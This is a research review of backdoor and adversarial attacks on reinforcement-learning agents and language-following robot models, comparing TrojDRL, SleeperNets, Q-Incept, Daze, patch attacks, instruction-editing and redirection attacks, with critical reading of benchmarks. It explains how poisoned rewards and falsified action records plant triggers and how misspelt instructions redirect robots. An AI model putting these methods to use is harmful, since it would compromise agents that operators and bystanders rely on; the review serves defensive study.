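- **TrojDRL** plants a fixed reward, +1 for the target action and −1 for any other. Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019), in *TrojDRL*, needed to poison as little as 0.025 percent of the training data. The attacker can also force the agent to take the target action at some of the triggered steps.
- **SleeperNets**, which Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024), in *SleeperNets*, introduced, waits until an episode is over. It then estimates how much reward followed each poisoned step and sets the planted reward to cancel it out.
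- **Q-Incept** comes from Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2025), in *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*. It keeps planted rewards within the task's normal range and falsifies the agent's actions as well. Where an action turned out well, it records that the agent took the target action instead.

A fixed planted reward can also spoil the agent's normal behaviour. Rathbun and colleagues (2024) describe a task with a fast and a slow route to the finish. The slow route passes through more states, so an agent that takes it meets the trigger more often, collects more planted rewards, and learns to prefer that route. The SleeperNets attack avoids this by correcting the reward of the step before each trigger.

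### A capped reward against an endless one

To show why reward limits matter, Rathbun and colleagues use a task with only two actions. The safe action leads to a state that pays 1 point per step for ever. The target action pays nothing and ends the episode. The first point arrives one step after the choice, so the safe action is worth

$$\gamma + \gamma^2 + \gamma^3 + \dots = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

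which is 99 when the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.99.

Suppose planted rewards must lie between 0 and 1, like the task's real ones. The attacker's best option is to give the target action a reward of 1 and the safe action a reward of 0. The target action is then worth 1 and the safe action still worth 99, so the agent learns to ignore the trigger. Forcing the agent to take the target action during training doesn't help, because the action still ends the episode and is still worth only 1.

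Without the limit, the attack is easy. If the attacker sets the reward to $c$ for the target action and $-c$ for the safe one, the attack works when $c > 99 - c$, which means any $c$ above 49.5. SleeperNets sets the amount automatically, planting a reward of −99 for the safe action to cancel everything that action earns later. But many training programs clip rewards to a fixed range, which turns the −99 back into 0. The victim could also detect the attack by flagging any reward that the task can't produce.

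Q-Incept gets around the limit by changing which action gets credit for the reward. The agent takes the safe action and goes on to earn 99, but its record lists the target action instead.

| Attack at $\gamma = 0.99$ | Apparent value of target action | Apparent value of safe action |
|---|---|---|
| SleeperNets, no limit | 1 | 0 |
| TrojDRL or SleeperNets, rewards from 0 to 1 | 1 | 99 |
| Q-Incept, rewards from 0 to 1 | 100 | 99 |

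The same reasoning applies to other tasks. Let $U$ and $L$ be the highest and lowest rewards the attacker may plant, and let $V_{\text{best}}$ and $V_{\text{target}}$ be the values of the states that the best action and the target action lead to. If triggers are rare, an attack that changes only rewards can make the target action look best when

$$U - L > \gamma\,(V_{\text{best}} - V_{\text{target}})$$

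The left side is the largest advantage the attacker can plant, and the right side is the reward the agent later loses by taking the target action. In the example, the two sides are 1 and 99. If the safe action gave only 0.005 per step and the limits stayed the same, the loss would be about 0.5, which is less than 1, so the capped attack would work. A task where large rewards are possible but rare is therefore easier to attack than one that gives close to the maximum reward at every step.

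### Seven environments with a reward limit

Rathbun and colleagues compared the three attacks in seven environments. In each attack, the attacker could plant only rewards within the range already observed. Four of the environments were Atari games. The others were Highway Merge, where the agent drives a car in simple traffic, Safety Car, where it drives a simulated robot to a goal, and CAGE-2, where it defends a computer network.

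The table gives the probability that the agent takes the target action when it observes the trigger, averaged over 100 episodes and five training runs.

| Environment | Target action | Steps poisoned | TrojDRL | SleeperNets | Q-Incept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | do nothing | 0.1% | 99.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Safety Car | accelerate | 0.1% | 54.0% | 87.0% | 100% |
| Q*bert | move right | 0.3% | 22.5% | 55.6% | 100% |
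| Pacman | do nothing | 0.3% | 13.5% | 11.3% | 100% |
| Frogger | move down | 0.3% | 4.4% | 0.0% | 100% |
| CAGE-2 | do nothing | 1% | 5.6% | 0.1% | 93.2% |
| Highway Merge | merge right | 10% | 1.2% | 1.5% | 61.6% |

Breakout is a poor environment for comparing attacks because all three succeed there almost every time. TrojDRL appears nearly perfect on Breakout but useless on Highway Merge, so testing it in only one of these environments would be misleading.

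Some of the low figures may not reflect the attack at all. Q*bert has six possible moves, so an agent choosing at random would move right 17 percent of the time, not far below TrojDRL's 22.5 percent. The table has no row for agents without a backdoor, so it doesn't show how often they take the target action anyway.

Which environments look harder to attack also depends on how much data the attacker poisons. When the poisoned share of Frogger data fell from 0.3 to 0.1 percent, TrojDRL's success rose from 4 to 44 percent and SleeperNets' from 0 to 46 percent. Both attacks also did better on Pacman with less poisoning. This may be because more triggered steps give the agent more chances to learn that the target action is bad. On Q*bert, TrojDRL did slightly worse with less poisoning, so Frogger looks harder to attack than Q*bert at 0.3 percent but easier at 0.1 percent.

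### The same attacks without the limit

A year earlier, SleeperNets had succeeded 100 percent of the time in all six environments in which Rathbun and colleagues tested it. There was no limit on planted rewards in those tests. Four of the environments appear in both studies:

| Environment | TrojDRL, no limit | TrojDRL, limit | SleeperNets, no limit | SleeperNets, limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 99.8% | 99.3% | 100% | 100% |
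| Q*bert | 98.4% | 22.5% | 100% | 55.6% |
| Safety Car | 86.7% | 54.0% | 100% | 87.0% |
| Highway Merge | 57.2% | 1.2% | 100% | 1.5% |

The two studies differ in more than the limit. The earlier one poisoned 0.5 percent of steps on Highway Merge, while the later one poisoned 10 percent. In the earlier study, the target action on Breakout was to move right, and the trigger in Safety Car was a pattern of distance readings, which the later study replaced with an on-off flag. The earlier study also trained three agents per setting instead of five, left out TrojDRL's forced actions, and reported each attack's best result over several reward sizes.

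Some of those rewards were very large for the task. On Highway Merge, TrojDRL planted rewards of 30 or 40, while agents in the later study earned about 15 in a whole episode.

A direct test on Q*bert suggests that the reward limit is the main cause of the drop. The game's processed rewards lie between 0 and 1, but without the limit, the attacks inserted rewards ranging from −5 to 6. When Rathbun and colleagues enforced the limit, both TrojDRL and SleeperNets became much less successful.

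*Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports similar contrasts for two other games. With unlimited rewards, TrojDRL reached 95.7 percent on Frogger and 98.6 percent on Pacman. TrojDRL's figures for Q*bert and Breakout in the same table match the 2024 study's to the decimal, so the table probably mixes old and new experiments.

These results mean that reward clipping, a single line of training code, can decide whether a backdoor attack works. If a study names the game but doesn't say whether rewards were clipped, readers are missing one of the most important facts about the test.

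### How much one action matters

The main explanation Rathbun and colleagues suggest for the differences between games is that single actions matter more in some than in others. A Breakout player can often stand still for several steps without losing anything. The robot in Safety Car accelerates so slowly that one wrong command changes little. In Frogger, however, moving down at the wrong moment can lose the game immediately.

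This fits the inequality above, since a target action that loses the agent more return needs a larger planted reward. But it is a conjecture, because the paper didn't measure how much return the target action loses in each game. The value network that Q-Incept trains could have provided an estimate. The action's name doesn't show how large the loss is. The target action is to do nothing in both Breakout and Pacman, yet TrojDRL succeeded 99 percent of the time in one game and 14 percent in the other.

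In a similar case from the 2024 study, the agent trades bitcoin once a day, and the target action is to bet everything on a fall in the price. The price rose steeply during the period covered by the data, so this should be a terrible action, but TrojDRL still succeeded 97.5 percent of the time. Rathbun and colleagues suggest that the attack works because the agent can reverse its bet the next day and so risks only one day's change in price. They didn't test this either, for example by making the agent hold each bet for a month.

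The best evidence comes from a fourth attack, BadRL, which also plants fixed rewards but poisons the states where the target action does the most harm. It did worse than TrojDRL in all six environments of the 2024 study, scoring 47 percent on Q*bert against TrojDRL's 98 percent. The game and its rules are the same for both attacks, so differences between games can't explain this gap. Rathbun and colleagues think BadRL does worse because the most important states are the hardest to poison. BadRL's triggered states may also be too alike for the agent to recognise the trigger elsewhere.

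### Crashes and quick learners

The attacks were less effective in Highway Merge than in any other environment. Rathbun and colleagues propose three reasons: a crash ends the episode, all the rewards are positive, and agents learn the task very quickly.

The effect of the crash rule depends on whether rewards are positive or negative. If every step gives a positive reward, an agent that crashes early loses most of the 15 points it would have earned. A capped reward can offer at most the reward for the best single step. If every step instead gave a negative reward, ending early would save the agent points, and the same crash rule could help the attacker.

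Only the quick-learning explanation has been tested. Agents trained on Highway Merge for 100,000 steps, compared with at least 10 million on the Atari games, so Q-Incept had little time to learn which actions turn out well. When Rathbun and colleagues gave it a value network they had already trained on the task, its success rate rose from 62 to 93 percent. The crash rule and rewards were unchanged, so most of Q-Incept's shortfall came from its poor value estimates. An attacker would need access to the victim's task in advance to train such a network.

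That test doesn't explain why TrojDRL and SleeperNets almost never succeed on Highway Merge, since neither uses such a network. To find out whether crashes are the cause, researchers could let the episode continue after a crash and change nothing else.

Rules that end the episode help gradient attacks on Atari games when the victim has finished training, because it no longer learns from its mistakes. During training, the victim learns to avoid the action that made it lose, just as the sumo adversaries learned not to fall. An environment that is easy to attack after training can therefore be hard to attack during it.

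### Many actions to choose from

Rathbun and colleagues are less sure why CAGE-2 is difficult. They suspect it is because the agent has many actions to choose from and because the target action, doing nothing, is bad in every situation. Having many actions could hinder TrojDRL and SleeperNets, because an agent that rarely takes the target action rarely receives the reward planted for it. Q-Incept can write the target action into the record even if the agent never takes it.

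These false records are essential to the attack on CAGE-2. When Q-Incept was tested without them, its success rate stayed below 5 percent, even though it still chose which steps to poison and planted the same kind of rewards.

Poisoning more data also helps, but only if the attack can already make the target action look worthwhile to the agent. On CAGE-2, Q-Incept's success rate rose from about 30 percent when it poisoned 0.5 percent of steps to 93 percent at 1 percent and 100 percent at 1.5 percent. TrojDRL never got above 6 percent and SleeperNets never got above 2 percent, even when they poisoned 2 percent of steps.

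An agent controlling a simulated robot sets the force of each motor instead of choosing from a list of actions. Rathbun and colleagues adapted TrojDRL and SleeperNets to three MuJoCo tasks, where the target action drove every motor fully in one direction. This makes the robot fall over or stop. They counted an action as a success if every motor's value was within 0.2 of the target, on a scale from −1 to 1.

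| Task | TrojDRL | SleeperNets | Daze |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 20.3% | 3.3% | 92.4% |
| Hopper | 25.6% | 7.5% | 94.1% |
| Reacher | 65.5% | 0.0% | 98.5% |

TrojDRL also cut the agents' normal score on HalfCheetah from 1,736 to 604, which a victim would surely notice. These results may reflect how the attacks were adapted more than anything about robots, since both attacks were designed for agents that choose from a list of actions. Rathbun and colleagues suggest that the attacks may need more substantial changes.

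The Daze attack needs no access to rewards. It uses a malicious simulator that makes the agent act at random for a while if the agent ignores the trigger. Random movements usually earn a robot very little reward, so the agent is punished even if rewards are limited. Daze should work better in tasks where single actions matter more, whereas TrojDRL seems to work worse in them. On Atari, Daze reached 99.9 percent on Frogger and 97.6 percent on Breakout, but that difference is too small to show whether this prediction is right.

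### Triggers that belong to the task

A trigger such as a checkerboard in the corner of a game screen never appears in normal play, so an attacker needs access to the agent's input after training, as well as during it, to display the pattern. *Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers* (Ashcraft and Karra, 2021) proposed triggers that can occur naturally in the task, which an attacker could produce by arranging objects. The environment's rules determine whether such a trigger exists.

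Ashcraft, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoors in DRL*, built four environments for studying backdoors, three of which have natural triggers:

- **LavaWorld:** the agent crosses a grid to a goal through a gap in a line of lava. The trigger multiplies every observed number by a constant or adds a constant to it, so it is not natural. The agent should then walk into the lava.
- **Randomized LavaWorld:** ten squares of lava lie in random places. The trigger is five of them in the shape of a cross, and the agent should step into that cross.
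- **Colorful Memory:** the agent sees a key or a ball, walks down a corridor and picks the matching object. The trigger is a pattern of colours on the walls, and the agent should pick the other object.
- **Modified Safety Gymnasium:** a robot car drives to a green circle and avoids a red one while blocks wander around. The trigger is two blocks at set angles from the car, which should then drive to the red circle.

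A natural trigger has to be rare, or the victim will come across it by accident. With six colours on nine squares, Colorful Memory has $6^9$, or about 10 million, possible patterns. A three-square version of the trigger would appear by chance in about one episode in 216. Agents also often picked the wrong object when they saw a pattern similar to the trigger. Ashcraft and colleagues reduced these errors by including similar patterns in the training data and rewarding normal behaviour when they appeared.

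A training run counted as successful if the agent performed correctly in at least 95 percent of episodes. For backdoored agents, the table shows their performance when the trigger is present.

| Environment | Ordinary agents that learned the task | Backdoored agents that learned the backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| LavaWorld | 92.2% of 450 | 53.8% of 450 |
| Randomized LavaWorld | 100% of 496 | 13.4% of 741 |
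| Colorful Memory | 50.0% of 180 | 67.2% of 360 |
| Modified Safety Gymnasium | 100% of 240 | 99.6% of 240 |

A backdoor can be hard to plant even in a task that agents learn easily. Every ordinary agent learned Randomized LavaWorld, but only about one in seven backdoored agents learned to respond to the cross that served as the trigger. Limits on the rewards an attacker can give can't explain this, because Ashcraft and colleagues controlled the whole training process and rewarded the agent for stepping into the right lava. The agent has to avoid lava everywhere except in one particular arrangement, which is probably harder to learn than responding to a trigger that changes every number it observes.

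The rewards may explain why the car was so much easier to attack. It receives a reward at every step for getting closer to the right circle, and when the trigger is present, it is rewarded for approaching the other circle instead. In the three grid worlds, the agent earns nothing until the end of the episode. But the car's training algorithm and network also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rewards.

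The share of training runs that succeed is more informative here than the performance of the finished agents. For Randomized LavaWorld, Ashcraft and colleagues report that backdoored agents responded correctly to the cross in 93 percent of episodes, but the researchers had selected agents that reached at least 90 percent. Ordinary agents scored 23 to 25 percent on the same measure, probably because reaching the goal without seeing the cross also counts as a correct response.

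The victim's training method also affects whether an attack works. *Angel or Demon* examines 14,664 combinations of backdoor attacks and techniques that help a network keep learning. Only one technique strengthened the backdoors, and the others weakened them. Researchers who compare environments should therefore use the same training method in each, or they may attribute an effect of the training to the task's rules.

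## What do simulated manipulation benchmarks show about attacks on robots that follow language?

Robots that follow written instructions are easy to attack in simulation. A small patch in the camera image can make them fail at tasks they normally complete, and a few changed letters in the instruction can make them do a different task. But many of the same robots also fail when someone moves the camera or rewords the instruction without meaning harm. An attack success rate therefore means little unless it is compared with the failure rate under similar changes made without an attacker. Nearly all of the evidence comes from one benchmark, LIBERO, and from attacks on models trained on its tasks.

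### The robots and their tasks

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. Developers usually start with a model that already handles images and text, then train it to imitate recordings of robots at work. Attacks commonly target OpenVLA, its successor OpenVLA-OFT, and π0 and π0.5 from the company Physical Intelligence. The model receives the instruction again each time it outputs new movements. OpenVLA outputs one movement at a time, while OpenVLA-OFT outputs a "chunk" of eight, and the robot carries out all eight before the model uses a new image.

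In LIBERO, each movement is a list of seven numbers. Three shift the gripper, three rotate it, and one opens or closes it. The designers of *LIBERO* (2023) wanted to study how robots carry knowledge from one task to the next, and they built 130 tasks for this purpose. Attack studies mostly use 40 of them, in four suites of ten:

- **Spatial:** the robot picks up a bowl from a described place and puts it on a plate.
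- **Object:** the robot puts an object in a basket, with a different object in each task.
- **Goal:** the objects and their positions are the same in every task, and only the instruction differs.
- **Long:** the tasks have several steps, such as putting two mugs on two plates.

These tasks combine the physics of the MuJoCo robots with the image input of the Atari games. A typical image has 224 by 224 pixels, which contain 150,528 colour values in total, and many victims also receive a second image from a camera on the robot's wrist. At the end of a run, the simulator checks whether the objects are where the instruction required.

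### A patch in the camera image

*Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Koh and colleagues, 2025) tests an attack called EDPA on three victim models. EDPA produces a patch of 50 by 50 pixels, about 5 percent of the image, that works on many different images. The attacker needs the weights of the victim's encoders, which turn images and words into internal representations, but not the weights of the part that chooses movements. EDPA adjusts the patch until the encoder represents the patched image very differently from the original and relates it differently to the instruction.

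Xu and colleagues ran each task 50 times and repeated the experiment with three random seeds, which gives 1,500 runs per suite. Their baseline was a patch of random noise. The table shows the share of runs in which the robot completed its task, averaged over the four suites.

| Victim | No attack | Random patch | EDPA patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 74.7% | 53.3% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.2% | 85.7% | 35.2% |
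| π0 | 85.4% | 80.6% | 53.9% |

The design of the patch matters, since EDPA does far more damage than noise to all three models. But OpenVLA is a poor choice for comparing attacks. Two older patch attacks, which need access to the whole network, cut its task success rate to at most 8 percent on every suite, so every attack looks nearly perfect. A patch of noise also lowers its success rate by 21 points.

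OpenVLA-OFT and π0 both use a wrist camera, and Xu and colleagues suggest that this second view makes them more robust. The comparison can't confirm this because the three models differ in other ways too. Xu and colleagues also noticed that the patches tend to look like robot arms, and suspect that the encoders rely too heavily on the arm's appearance because it is in nearly every training image.

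Xu and colleagues pasted a separate, printable-looking patch into each camera's image. A real sticker on the table would move through the wrist camera's view as the arm moved, so this experiment doesn't test what a printed patch would do.

### The same attack in another team's hands

A shared benchmark lets a second team check a result using the same victims, tasks and test of success. In *Beyond Patch Removal*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) optimised new EDPA patches and got very similar results. The table shows success rates from both studies.

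| Victim and suite | Team | No attack | Random patch | EDPA patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, Goal | Xu | 97.2% | 94.9% | 19.2% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, Goal | Wu | 94.0% | 95.0% | 20.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, Long | Xu | 95.1% | 71.9% | 13.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, Long | Wu | 91.0% | 80.0% | 9.0% |
| OpenVLA, Long | Xu | 51.9% | 25.1% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA, Long | Wu | 54.2% | 24.2% | 0.8% |

This is between a rerun and a replication, because it tested new patches on the same victim models. The original result therefore didn't depend on a single patch that happened to work well.

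### After the patch is gone

Wu, Guo and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether a robot recovers once the patch is gone. They let the patch disturb OpenVLA-OFT for a while, saved the simulator's state, and continued from there without the patch. The robot had as many steps left as it would have had in an undisturbed run.

Two seconds of wrong movements might be enough to stop a robot from recovering, whatever caused the errors. To test this, Wu, Guo and colleagues added random errors to the movements of an unpatched robot, each as large as the error the patch had caused at the same point. In another version, the errors always pushed in the same direction. The table shows how often the robot still completed its task after five chunks (two seconds) of disturbance. It covers 69 episodes for Long and 89 for Goal.

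| Disturbance before recovery | Long | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Random patch | 95.7% | 93.3% |
| Random errors of matching size | 89.9% | 93.3% |
| Errors of matching size in one direction | 87.0% | 85.4% |
| EDPA patch | 36.2% | 39.3% |

The attack therefore leaves the robot in situations that are much harder to recover from than you would expect from the size of its errors. These baselines are unusually good because they separate the effect of the attack from the effects of covering part of the image and of moving badly.

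"Recover" here means finishing before the step limit. Every failed run reached that limit with all objects still in the workspace, so some of these robots might have succeeded with more time.

The experiment depends on starting different runs from exactly the same state, but LIBERO's saved states left out the gripper's current command, the last observation and some variables used to place and draw the furniture. Two runs could therefore have diverged before the attacker did anything. After a restart, some pixels differed by as much as 198 on the 0–255 scale, even though the saved physics was identical. Wu, Guo and colleagues saved the missing information and checked that a restarted run repeated the original movements exactly.

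### Editing the instruction

Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *SABER*, edited the instruction and left the images unchanged. Their attacker is a small language model that can misspell words, replace them or add clauses, up to a limit of 200 character edits. They used reinforcement learning on seven tasks from each suite to train it to make π0.5 fail. They then tested it on the other three tasks in each suite, against π0.5 and five models it had not been trained against.

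| Victim | Success without attack | Success under SABER |
|---|---|---|
| π0 | 91.7% | 65.0% |
| π0.5 | 96.7% | 80.0% |
| GR00T-N1.5 | 98.3% | 83.3% |
| X-VLA | 86.7% | 66.7% |
| InternVLA-M1 | 95.0% | 75.0% |
| DeepThinkVLA | 95.0% | 70.0% |

Average success fell from 100 to 51 percent on the Goal suite, but by only 9 to 16 points on the other suites. This makes sense because in Goal the scene doesn't indicate which task the robot should do.

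The test ran only five episodes of each task. Each victim's result on a suite comes from 15 episodes, so a single episode changes it by 6.7 points. An untrained language model with the same editing tools lowered success by 14.5 points, while SABER lowered it by 16.7, a difference of about one episode in 60. Training may have made the attacker more efficient, but this is weak evidence that it made the attacker more harmful.

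### Making the robot do something else

An attacker may want a robot to do something specific rather than just fail. In *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, Puthumanaillam, Dongre and colleagues (2026) looked for small edits to an instruction that make a robot complete a different task. The edited instruction must still read like the original and may not mention the attacker's goal. In their example, the instruction "put the bowl on the staove" leads the robot to put the bowl on a plate.

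The search first records the victim's movements when asked for the original task and when asked directly for the attacker's task. It then tries many edits and gives higher scores to those that make the victim move as if it had received the direct request. A wrong movement changes the later images, so the search runs the best candidates in the simulator, adds the resulting images to its collection and scores the next edits on those too.

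An attack counts as successful only if the robot completes the attacker's task and fails the original one. Puthumanaillam and colleagues attacked only episodes in which the victim could do both tasks when asked plainly.

| Victim | Original task, no attack | Attacker's task, asked directly | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 69.4% | 91.8% |
| MolmoAct | 86.6% | 82.1% | 93.4% |
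| π0.5 | 94.2% | 91.7% | 97.5% |
| Octo | 75.1% | 70.8% | 88.6% |
| SmolVLA | 88.8% | 85.4% | 94.7% |
| GR00T-N1 | 93.9% | 92.6% | 96.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 94.8% | 93.9% |
| π0-FAST | 85.5% | 82.9% | 95.6% |
| VLA-0 | 94.7% | 91.9% | 82.8% |

The last column covers only some episodes. If the first two columns come from the same episodes, the attack redirects OpenVLA in between 43 and 64 percent of them, not 92 percent. The selection is reasonable for testing whether an edit can redirect a capable robot, but it makes weak victims look as easy to control as strong ones.

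Some of the figures reported without an attack may not come from these experiments. The figures for OpenVLA, OpenVLA-OFT and π0-FAST match earlier published results to the decimal, and the 94.2 percent given for π0.5 is the usual published figure for π0.

These attack success rates are far higher than SABER's, but SABER's attacker learned from some tasks and was tested on others. Here, the search and the final test use the same episode, with a fixed starting state and random seed. The result shows that a harmful edit nearly always exists for a given starting state, but not that the edit would still work if the bowl were a few centimetres away, as an attacker in a real kitchen would need it to.

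The robot may also have been trained on the attacker's task. *Dynamic Mixture of Progressive Parameter-Efficient Expert Library for Lifelong Robot Learning* (2025) lists LIBERO's instructions and gives 50 demonstrations for each task. Putting the bowl on the stove and putting it on the plate are both in the Goal suite, so the misspelling in this example switches the robot from one trained task to another. Making it perform a task it wasn't trained on could be much harder.

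One of the defences similarly depends on the benchmark, because it replaces each instruction with the nearest one on a list of known tasks. It cut the attack's success rate against π0.5 on the Goal suite from 95.1 to 7.4 percent. This matching is easy when the list has ten entries, but a robot that accepts any request has no such list. Ordinary spelling correction, which needs no list of tasks, cut the success rate to 31.8 percent.

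### Failure without an attacker

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well these models cope with changes that weren't designed as attacks. It has 10,030 variants of LIBERO's tasks, each with one kind of change. Some variants put the camera up to twice as far away or turn it by 2 to 10 degrees. Others start the arm in a different pose, reword the instruction, alter the light or the background, blur the image, or move and add objects. According to *DIVA* (2026), the standard procedure is to train the tested models only on the original LIBERO and run each variant once.

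The table shows success rates. Those for π0.5 come from *ΔWAM* (2026), which compares a newer model with earlier ones on the same benchmark.

| Change | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5% | 97.1% | 94.2% | 96.9% |
| Camera | 0.8% | 56.4% | 13.8% | 75.4% |
| Arm's starting pose | 3.5% | 31.9% | 6.0% | 77.5% |
| Wording | 23.0% | 79.5% | 58.8% | 85.6% |
| Light | 8.1% | 88.7% | 85.0% | 96.9% |
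| Background | 34.8% | 93.3% | 81.4% | 94.6% |
| Image noise | 15.2% | 75.8% | 79.0% | 89.7% |
| Layout | 28.5% | 74.2% | 68.9% | 85.7% |

Some of these changes lower task success more than an attack does. π0 completes 54 percent of its tasks with an EDPA patch in view, but only 14 percent when someone moves the camera. OpenVLA fails almost every task in both cases. An attacker may therefore not need an optimised patch to stop a robot that runs either model.

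The results for SABER look less alarming beside the row for wording. SABER lowers success by 27 points for π0, 17 for π0.5 and 20 for X-VLA. In the LIBERO-Plus results, instructions reworded by a language model lower success by 35, 11 and 22 points for the same models, although the rewording was not meant to cause failure. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ and the reworded instructions can be long and full of irrelevant detail. But measuring how much SABER's attacker contributes would require a baseline of harmless edits of the same length.

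π0.5 holds up much better than the older models, so fragility on this scale isn't inevitable. *ΔWAM* reports an even higher overall score for its own model, 87.8 percent against 85.7 for π0.5. However, its results for the seven kinds of change average only about 83 percent when weighted by the numbers of variants in *DIVA*.

### How much the attacker adds

The most useful comparison is between random changes and changes of the same kind chosen by a search for the worst case. *Eva-VLA* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison for three kinds of change: rotating important objects, moving a light around the scene and varying its strength, and placing ordinary pictures, such as barcodes, on the table. The search tried ten settings in each of 50 rounds, adjusting them towards those that made the robot fail.

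The table gives average success over the four suites. In each pair, the first figure is for random settings and the second for the worst settings found.

| Victim | No change | Objects rotated | Light changed | Picture on table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 44% / 17% | 62% / 37% | 67% / 29% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.3% | 58% / 32% | 74% / 52% | 79% / 44% |
| UniVLA | 92.7% | 51% / 12% | 88% / 66% | 86% / 36% |
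| π0.5 | 96.0% | 65% / 14% | 95% / 88% | 88% / 54% |

OpenVLA-OFT loses 63 points when the search chooses how to rotate the objects, but random rotation alone accounts for 37 of them. When the search chooses where to place pictures on the table, the model loses 51 points, and random placement accounts for only 16.

The rotations could put objects in any orientation, including on their sides. A robot may need a different grip for a cup on its side, so a failure might reflect a harder task instead of a mistake about what the camera shows. The light and the pictures leave the physical task unchanged, so their results are easier to interpret.

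Subtracting the random result separates two risks, and the failures that remain still matter. The random figure is closer to what the robot's owner should expect when conditions happen to be bad, while the worst case shows what an attacker could achieve if they controlled the scene and could test hundreds of arrangements.

### What a single benchmark can hide

Scores on the original LIBERO are now so high that *See What Matters* (2026) calls them highly saturated. This helps attack studies because added failures are easy to see when the victim almost never fails on its own. But a high score may mean that the victim has memorised 40 tasks. Fei and colleagues found that several models coped well with extra objects in the scene but did much worse when the target object was somewhere new.

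OpenVLA-OFT did about as well on the Object suite with a blank instruction as with the original one. The only large drop reported was on Long, which is puzzling because a robot without an instruction should do badly on Goal too.

They also replaced the object named in the instruction with another one in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup. Success fell almost to zero, especially for OpenVLA-OFT, which tended to pick up the original object anyway. This conflicts with the redirection study, where OpenVLA-OFT completed the attacker's task in 97 percent of Object episodes when asked directly. If the model ignores the named object, a misspelt instruction can't reliably redirect it to another one. The choice of alternative tasks may explain part of the conflict, but settling it would require running both tests on the same checkpoint.

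A model's name isn't enough to identify the victim of an attack. *ΔWAM* lists two LIBERO-Plus success rates for π0 with a moved camera: 13.8 percent in results published earlier and 61.0 percent in a rerun. An attack that left π0 with 40 percent success would look weaker than the camera shift when compared with the earlier results, but stronger when compared with the rerun.

In simulation, all five of these attack studies used only LIBERO. Results for ordinary changes suggest that this is a serious limitation. *ΔWAM* also reports scores on RoboTwin 2.0-Plus, which makes the same seven kinds of change as LIBERO-Plus, but to tasks for two-armed robots. Changing the light has no effect on π0.5's success rate in LIBERO-Plus, but lowers it from 78.4 to 49.6 percent in RoboTwin 2.0-Plus. With a different starting pose, π0.5 succeeds in 77.5 percent of LIBERO-Plus variants but only 27.6 percent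 of those in RoboTwin 2.0-Plus. Robustness to attacks could vary just as much between simulators.

Testing attacks on more robust models would also make LIBERO more informative. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 varied demonstrations, which raised its success rate with a moved camera from 55.6 to 92.8 percent. With a different starting pose, its success rate was still only 30.3 percent. If a patch defeated this model as easily as the original, fragility to camera changes would no longer plausibly explain the attack's success.

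## Do attacks found in simulation work outside it?

Some attacks work on a real robot much as they did in the simulator that produced them. The best evidence comes from a four-legged robot that fell under the same conditions in the simulator and in the real world. But researchers have run few tests of this kind. In many experiments described as "real-world", they build a new attack on the physical robot instead of testing one found in simulation. This shows that the robot has a weakness, but not that a simulator would have predicted it.

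### Where an attack can get lost

The sim-to-real gap is the difference between a simulator and the physical or deployed system. An attack that works in simulation can fail outside it for reasons unrelated to the victim's robustness.

Outside simulation, an attacker may lack access they had inside it, such as the ability to rewrite a camera image. Adversarial policies and printed patches don't need that access.

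*Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) lists three difficulties with attacks printed on paper: cameras add noise and shift colours, printers can't reproduce every colour the attacker computed, and nobody can mount a patch at exactly the planned position and angle.

The physics may also differ. A simulator can apply a force of exactly 15 newtons to a robot's foot for a fiftieth of a second, which a person with a stick couldn't reproduce. Even if the attack causes a mistake, the agent acts again a moment later and may correct it, and a test that counts misread images won't measure that correction.

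Pan and colleagues ran one of the first physical attacks on a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The policy controlled an Anki Vector, a small toy robot that drove around a closed playground using its camera. It had learned to avoid collisions by going forward, turning left or turning right. The attack used a patch meant to make the robot choose the worst of these three actions. To make the patch work in imperfect conditions, Pan and colleagues optimised it over many random crops, rotations and changes of brightness and contrast. They then mounted it in five positions and viewed it from 50 angles. The table shows how often the attack succeeded.

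| Position of the patch | Attacker knows the network | Attacker can only query it |
|---|---|---|
| In front | 55% | 50% |
| Left | 33% | 29% |
| Right | 37% | 31% |
| Above | 42% | 33% |
| Below | 48% | 38% |

Moving the patch away from the front lowered the attack's success rate by 7 to 22 percentage points, so alignment clearly matters. It is harder to say how much the patch itself contributed. A robot choosing at random would pick the worst of three actions a third of the time, and several of the success rates are no higher than that. A trained robot should pick it much less often, but any unfamiliar sheet of paper might confuse it, and the results include no blank or randomly coloured sheet for comparison.

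### Legged robots

In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared simulation with reality much more closely. They attacked a walking policy for ANYmal, a four-legged robot. The policy had been used in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a contest for robots in underground environments, and it rarely fails in ordinary use.

Shi and colleagues trained another policy, the attacker, in simulation to make the robot fall. The attacker chose only six numbers, while the victim observes 341. Three were errors in the robot's estimate of its own orientation, of at most 3 degrees, and three were commands to walk or turn, at no more than 0.5 metres per second or 0.5 radians per second. Shi and colleagues also limited how quickly the attack could change. Without such limits, the learned attacks flipped between extremes, which real sensor errors seldom do.

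They then ran the same attack in the simulator and on the robot:

| Largest orientation error | Simulated robot | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| 2 degrees | stays up | stays up |
| 3 degrees | falls | falls (stopped just before it hit the ground) |

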